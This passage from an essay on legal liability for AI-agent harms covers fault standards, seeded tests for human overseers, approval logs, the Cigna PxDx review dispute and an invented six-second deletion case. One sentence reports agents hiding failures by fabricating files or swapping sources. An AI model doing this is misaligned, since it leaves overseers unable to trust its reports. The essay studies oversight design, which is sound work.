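The last of these is the least strict, because a claimant still has to prove a defect. The Future of Life Institute considers that a serious obstacle when the developer holds the evidence about design and training. It compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which are dangerous even when handled carefully. AI's usefulness alone doesn't defeat the comparison, since blasting is useful too. A better objection is that most AI agents do ordinary office work, where disasters on this scale are very unlikely. The institute's thresholds answer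 that objection but create a sharp boundary. If an agent killed 100 people in a year, their families would not have to prove fault, but they would if it killed 99.

One part of the institute's bill also depends on foreseeability. A company that publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can run or alter the model, would be liable for five years for catastrophic harm from later versions, but only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable". Courts would have to decide what the company should have expected strangers to do with its model, which is a should-have-known test.

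The economic argument for making developers liable is that they can often prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose 500 deployers use an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files, and each expects to lose $10,000 a year. A screen that clearly shows what each deletion will remove would cost the developer $2 million to build and cut those losses by 60%, saving $3 million in the first year. No single deployer would pay for it, since each would save only $6,000 a year, but a developer that had to cover the losses would build it.

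In theory the developer might build the safer agent anyway, because well-informed deployers would pay up to $6,000 a year more for it. In practice, deployers can rarely tell how much safer one agent is than another. Developers may also shift the losses by contract. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers routinely push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model, and its strict liability bill would void such terms. These contracts do not take away an injured stranger's rights. A law firm quoted by PYMNTS notes that they "do not bind consumers or regulators". But they can leave a deployer paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect.

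Strict liability for developers could make deployers careless. If a deployer could save $100,000 a year in wages by halving its review team, and the developer had to pay for the resulting $300,000 of extra damage, the deployer would gain from the cut. The usual remedy is to let the developer recover part of the money from a deployer whose negligence contributed to the damage. The AI LEAD Act's remedy would be narrower. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Act would make a deployer liable for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. Giving overseers more requests than they can read is neither, so claimants would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

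### Whether to hold organisations to a stricter standard than overseers

The people who decide how many requests an overseer gets, and what she sees about each one, usually have better information than she does. If a deployer has 50 overseers, each of whom misses two harmful requests a year that later come to light, the deployer sees 100 mistakes a year, or about two a week. Each overseer sees only her own two, perhaps months apart, and may learn nothing from them. The deployer can find out whether the mistakes cluster at the end of long shifts, or on screens that hide the folder name. It can fairly be blamed for missing a pattern that no single overseer could see.

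A deployer can also insure, as a business expense, against damages that would bankrupt an overseer. The concern for liberty that supports subjective tests is much weaker when a company faces a fine. These arguments favour judging deployers and developers by what they should have known, while requiring more than that before the law punishes an overseer.

The strongest objection, from the Tempe case, is that an overseer would have less reason to watch the road instead of her phone if only organisations were liable for carelessness. Her employer could still dismiss her, and would have more reason to if it had to pay for her mistakes, but the threat of dismissal may not be enough where lives are at stake. However, a driver who streams a programme may well be reckless, and a higher threshold for overseers would not protect someone who knew that she was putting people in danger.

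Another objection is that a lower threshold for organisations might discourage them from using overseers at all. A deployer that assigns people to review an agent's actions creates a record of what they missed, which a competitor without reviewers would not have. The law can prevent this by treating the absence of any oversight as a breach in itself where an agent can do serious harm. However, an automated check sometimes catches more than tired reviewers would, and a deployer that relies on one for good reason should not be worse off than a deployer that hires people to approve actions without examining them.

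The distinction also fails for very small operations. Grigorev chose his agent's permissions, set his own pace and watched the command run, so he could be judged as a deployer or as an overseer. It would make sense to judge each decision by the role in which he made it. He had time to think when he set up the agent, so he would be held to ordinary care for that, and he would be judged more leniently for what he failed to notice while it was running.

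Some managers have little more power than the overseer. A team leader may set the daily quota only because a director has cut the budget. If the law made her personally liable under a should-have-known test, she could replace the overseer as the crumple zone, blamed for harm she had little power to prevent. That test should therefore apply to the organisation. To punish a manager personally, a prosecutor should have to prove that she knew the workload or the tools made serious harm likely and that she had the authority to change them.

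## Recording oversight and judging a harmful approval

A court can apply these standards fairly only if it knows what the overseer saw, how long she had and what her employer had told her. A deployer therefore needs to assign overseers reviews they can carry out, and record what the overseers do, before any harm occurs.

### Setting up reviews that people can do

The simplest improvement is to ask overseers for fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement and leaving the rest to automated checks. Suppose an overseer gets 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, and one in 1,000 is harmful. If her employer sends her only the 20 riskiest, which include 80% of the harmful ones, she has up to 24 minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. The share of harmful requests in her queue also rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, which should help a little,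 because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. But the other 20% of harmful requests never reach her, so the automated checks have to catch them.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows the overseer all the changes at once, so she can see how related changes fit together. Batch review suits only work that she can undo, so a deletion with no backup still needs approval beforehand.

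The approval screen should not rely on the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or quietly replacing sources they could not reach. For a deletion, the software can get the folder's owner, the number of records and the date of the last backup directly from the storage system. For the most serious decisions, before she sees the agent's proposal, the overseer can also write down what she expects the task to change, which leaves a record of her reasoning.

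Time limits on shifts have some support from airport security. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, described a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when they were busy. Twenty minutes is therefore a sensible but unproven limit for continuous watching. A deployer could find a better limit for its own overseers by comparing their seeded-test results at different times after a break.

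Overseers also need to be able to refuse or delay a request without risking their jobs. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed treatment requests at the US health insurer Cigna. Day caught mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. She also worked more slowly than many colleagues. Cigna's monthly spreadsheet allotted four minutes to a typical request for advance approval, which Day understood as a maximum and Cigna called an average. In 2020 the company told her to raise her productivity score or face possible dismissal. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee and says it expects thorough reviews in every case.

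Day had the formal power to overrule a nurse, but by her account, taking the time to use it well put her job at risk. She also said nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions. A deployer that measures its overseers' speed should also measure their mistakes and let them put a dangerous request on hold without counting it against them.

### Seeded tests at airports

Many airports test their screeners with false threats. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to remarks the psychologist Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. A deployer could test the people overseeing its AI agents the same way by planting harmful requests for them to review, as long as the software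 discards any approval of a planted request.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of projected threats. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who score too low from screening until they retrain and pass a test. These catch rates do not show whether projecting threats makes screeners better. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that regular feedback could help, but they did not compare screeners with and without the system.

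There is better evidence that the tests measure how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

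A single screener's score means little until she has taken many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the individual. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests:

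new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the known reliability, and k is the new number of tests divided by the old number. For 20 tests, k is 0.2, so the reliability is about 0.32. The table applies the formula to overseers, assuming that 3% of their requests are tests and that the airport's results also hold for overseers.

| Tests per overseer | Reliability | Working days needed at 400 requests a day | Working days needed at 20 requests a day |
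|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 2 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 9 | 167 |
| 170 | 0.80 | 15 | 284 |
| 390 | 0.90 | 33 | 650 |

Sending an overseer fewer requests therefore makes her individual performance harder to measure. The deployer can plant more tests or use the results to judge the whole system instead of each person. With 50 overseers who each review 20 requests a day, it would collect 100 test results in four days, enough to reveal a serious problem with its reviews but not to identify the weakest reviewer.

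The tests also have to look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats and judged that 34% contained visible flaws or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overseers might similarly learn to recognise planted requests instead of dangerous ones. A deployer can make planted requests harder to spot by basing them on the agent's near misses.

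Deployers can make the results look better by planting only obvious dangers. Easy tests do not separate good screeners from poor ones, so the figure of 100 tests applies only if the average catch rate is below 90%. Deployers should also plant harmless requests that look alarming, so they can count needless refusals.

### What each record can prove

The table sets out five kinds of record that a deployer can keep, and how people could manipulate them.

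| Record | What it can prove about awareness or recklessness | What it can prove about reasonable care | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen | What she could have known, but not what she took in | Whether a careful person could have seen the danger | The deployer shows the danger in small type, so that it can later say the warning was there |
| Reading time | If very short, that she must have known she had not read the request | Whether she had time to carry out a required check | She leaves requests open while doing something else |
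| Refusals | If she refused a similar request, that she probably understood the danger | Whether she treated risky requests differently from routine ones | She refuses a few harmless requests to look attentive |
| Warnings received | That she knew of the risk, if she read them | Whether she acted on a clear instruction | She leaves them unopened, or the deployer sends so many that nobody can read them all |
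| Seeded-test results | If she saw them, that she knew she was missing harmful requests | How well she usually does, but not what she did this time | She learns to recognise the tests, or the deployer plants easy ones |

Deployers should save the screen exactly as the overseer saw it. Many systems log the full text of a command, but the overseer may have seen only the agent's one-line summary, with the command behind a link. An investigator who reads the log could then wrongly assume that the overseer was shown the dangerous command.

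Reading time is better evidence that an overseer skipped a check than that she did it. If a check takes 40 seconds, an overseer who approved after six seconds did not do it, but one who approved after 60 may have done the check or something else. Patterns are more informative than single times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for overseers who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.

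To show that an overseer read an emailed warning, the deployer could ask her a short question about its content, such as which folder the agent had nearly deleted. Her answer would be much better evidence than a receipt showing that her computer had opened the email.

The deployer should also record the agent's instructions, permissions and safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using such evidence after a harm to trace the human choices behind it. For example, they would treat an AI system's safety design as evidence of how much care people had taken. Without these records, investigators may learn far more about the overseer than about the people who configured the agent.

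Mitchell and colleagues warn that detailed monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that measures tend to become less useful once people have a reason to manipulate them. They suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining. Overseers have less reason to cheat on a test if failing it doesn't lead to disciplinary action.

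### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

One well-documented dispute over reading times concerns doctors at Cigna, although the system they used, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), was not an AI agent. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a medical bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers the treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

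One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, at one minute each. If the figures are right, the doctors cannot have read most of the patients' files, and they must have known it.

The timing does not prove that the denials were wrong, though some were, including the refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that an independent reviewer later found medically necessary. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that the chair of a congressional committee saw the high rate of successful appeals as a sign that patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so, so the success rate of appeals is weak evidence about the other 95% of denials.

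Cigna replied that the story contained factual errors and gross mischaracterisations. It said PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients have received them, so it does not prevent anyone from getting care. It also said that the software matches codes without using algorithms or AI, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors review the mismatches. The criticism was about how doctors handled the remaining claims, so the 94% figure does not rebut it. Cigna's point about simple, cheap procedures is more persuasive. If a diagnosis code is enough to decide a claim, a doctor may have little to add, and an insurer could openly let software decide.

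Patients who sued Cigna over denied claims say that its insurance plans promised them a doctor's decision. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of their case proceed. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that their allegations were true, held that Cigna could not reasonably interpret the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California statute also requires a qualified health professional to make such denials, and he thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

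The judge did not have to decide what any doctor knew about a particular patient. The plans and the statute required a qualified person to make the decision, so a signature alone was not enough. A rule requiring overseers to open dangerous requests would work the same way. An overseer who approved such a request without opening it would break the rule, whatever she was thinking.

Records also helped Cigna. A company medical officer said that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the six patients. Those three patients had no evidence to contradict her, so they could not pursue their claims about the use of PxDx.

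In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and rejected the allegation about 1.2-second reviews. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate.

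### A deletion approved in six seconds

In this invented case, an agent is freeing up storage space for a company. It asks to delete a folder, and the screen says "Delete customers_live: 40,000 records, no backup". The overseer approves after six seconds, and the loss costs the company $50,000. She says she took the request for routine tidying. She had no quota to meet. The company's records also show the following:

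- Earlier that month, the company emailed its overseers about two near misses, in which the agent had asked to delete live customer folders. The agent had made about 900 deletion requests that month. She opened both emails.
- The second email told overseers to check who owned a folder before approving its deletion, which takes about 40 seconds.
- Since then she had approved 30 deletions, including this one, without checking the owner of any of them.
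- She had caught 12 of 20 seeded tests and had seen her score. Trained peers catch 75%.

The test score looks damaging, because 12 out of 20 is only 60%. But a person's score on 20 tests depends heavily on luck. A common way to calculate the range of true catch rates compatible with a score, at 95% confidence, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With a score (p) of 0.6, 20 tests (n) and the usual z of 1.96, the range is about 39% to 78%. This includes her peers' 75%, so the score cannot prove that she is worse than they are. An overseer with a true rate of exactly 75% would catch 12 or fewer of the 20 about 10% of the time. If she had caught 60 out of 100, the range would be about 50% to 69%, which would be good evidence that her true rate is below theirs, but would still not show how carefully she read this request.

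Under the **actual knowledge** standard, she is not at fault. She had time to read and understand the message, which was short enough to read in two or three seconds. But she could also have glanced at it and clicked out of habit, and nothing in the record shows which she did. If she had messaged a colleague that the agent was about to wipe the customer files, she would be at fault.

**Wilful blindness** doesn't cover her either, because the record does not show that she believed the folder was probably live. She had learned from the emails that about one in 450 deletion requests had involved live customer data, which is far from a high probability. Skipping a check out of impatience is also different from skipping it to avoid learning the answer.

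She was probably reckless. At the rate in the emails, 30 unchecked deletions had about a 6% chance of including at least one live customer folder (1 − (1 − 2/900)^30). That was a substantial risk, given what customers could lose, and saving 40 seconds was a poor reason to take it. She knew about the danger and had instructions for avoiding it. She could say she had forgotten the emails, which would be believable if she had checked the other 29 folders and missed only this one. It is harder to believe after 30 omissions in a row, although a criminal court might still acquit her because it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Her test score slightly strengthens the case for recklessness, because she knew she had missed eight harmful requests.

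She is at fault under the **reasonable care** standard. If her time costs $60 an hour, the check costs about $0.67. The expected loss from each unchecked deletion was about $111 ($50,000 × 2/900), so the check would be worthwhile even if it worked only half the time. Her peers' 75% catch rate does not excuse her, because she skipped a simple check that anyone could have done and that would probably have revealed that the folder was live. Her repeated failure to follow a written instruction could also count as the gross departure that criminal negligence requires.

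The table shows what happens if one fact changes at a time.

| Standard | Original facts | She never got the warnings | The screen hid the deletion | Her quota allowed eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Wilful blindness | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Recklessness | Probably at fault | Probably not at fault | Not at fault | Depends on whether she could put the request on hold |
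| Reasonable care | At fault | Probably at fault | Probably not at fault | Depends on whether she could put the request on hold |

If the company had sent the warnings to an old address, there would be little evidence that she knew of the risk. Her 30 quick approvals would no longer show that she was ignoring an instruction, because she would not have received it. She would probably still have failed to take reasonable care, since the screen showed that the folder held live customer records and had no backup. But her failure would be less serious, and the company would share the blame because it had not made sure its warnings arrived.

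Suppose she got the warnings, but the screen showed only "Free up archive space", with the deletion command behind a link. She could not tell from this that it was a deletion, so even an overseer who always checked the folder's owner before approving one would not have known to check here. Her habit of skipping the check would therefore not have caused the loss. She would be careless only if she had been told, or had good reason to realise, that she should open the link. Otherwise the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed or chose the screen.

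With a quota of eight seconds a request, she would have to review 3,600 requests in an eight-hour shift and could not do a 40-second check on each deletion without falling behind. Using the other two seconds would have made no difference. If she could have put deletions on hold without penalty, she should have done so, and the original conclusions would stand. If she had asked for more time and her manager had told her to keep up, as Day says happened at Cigna, it would be unfair to blame her for skipping the check. The two emails would then be better evidence against the manager, who knew about the near misses and the 40-second check but still set the quota at eight seconds.
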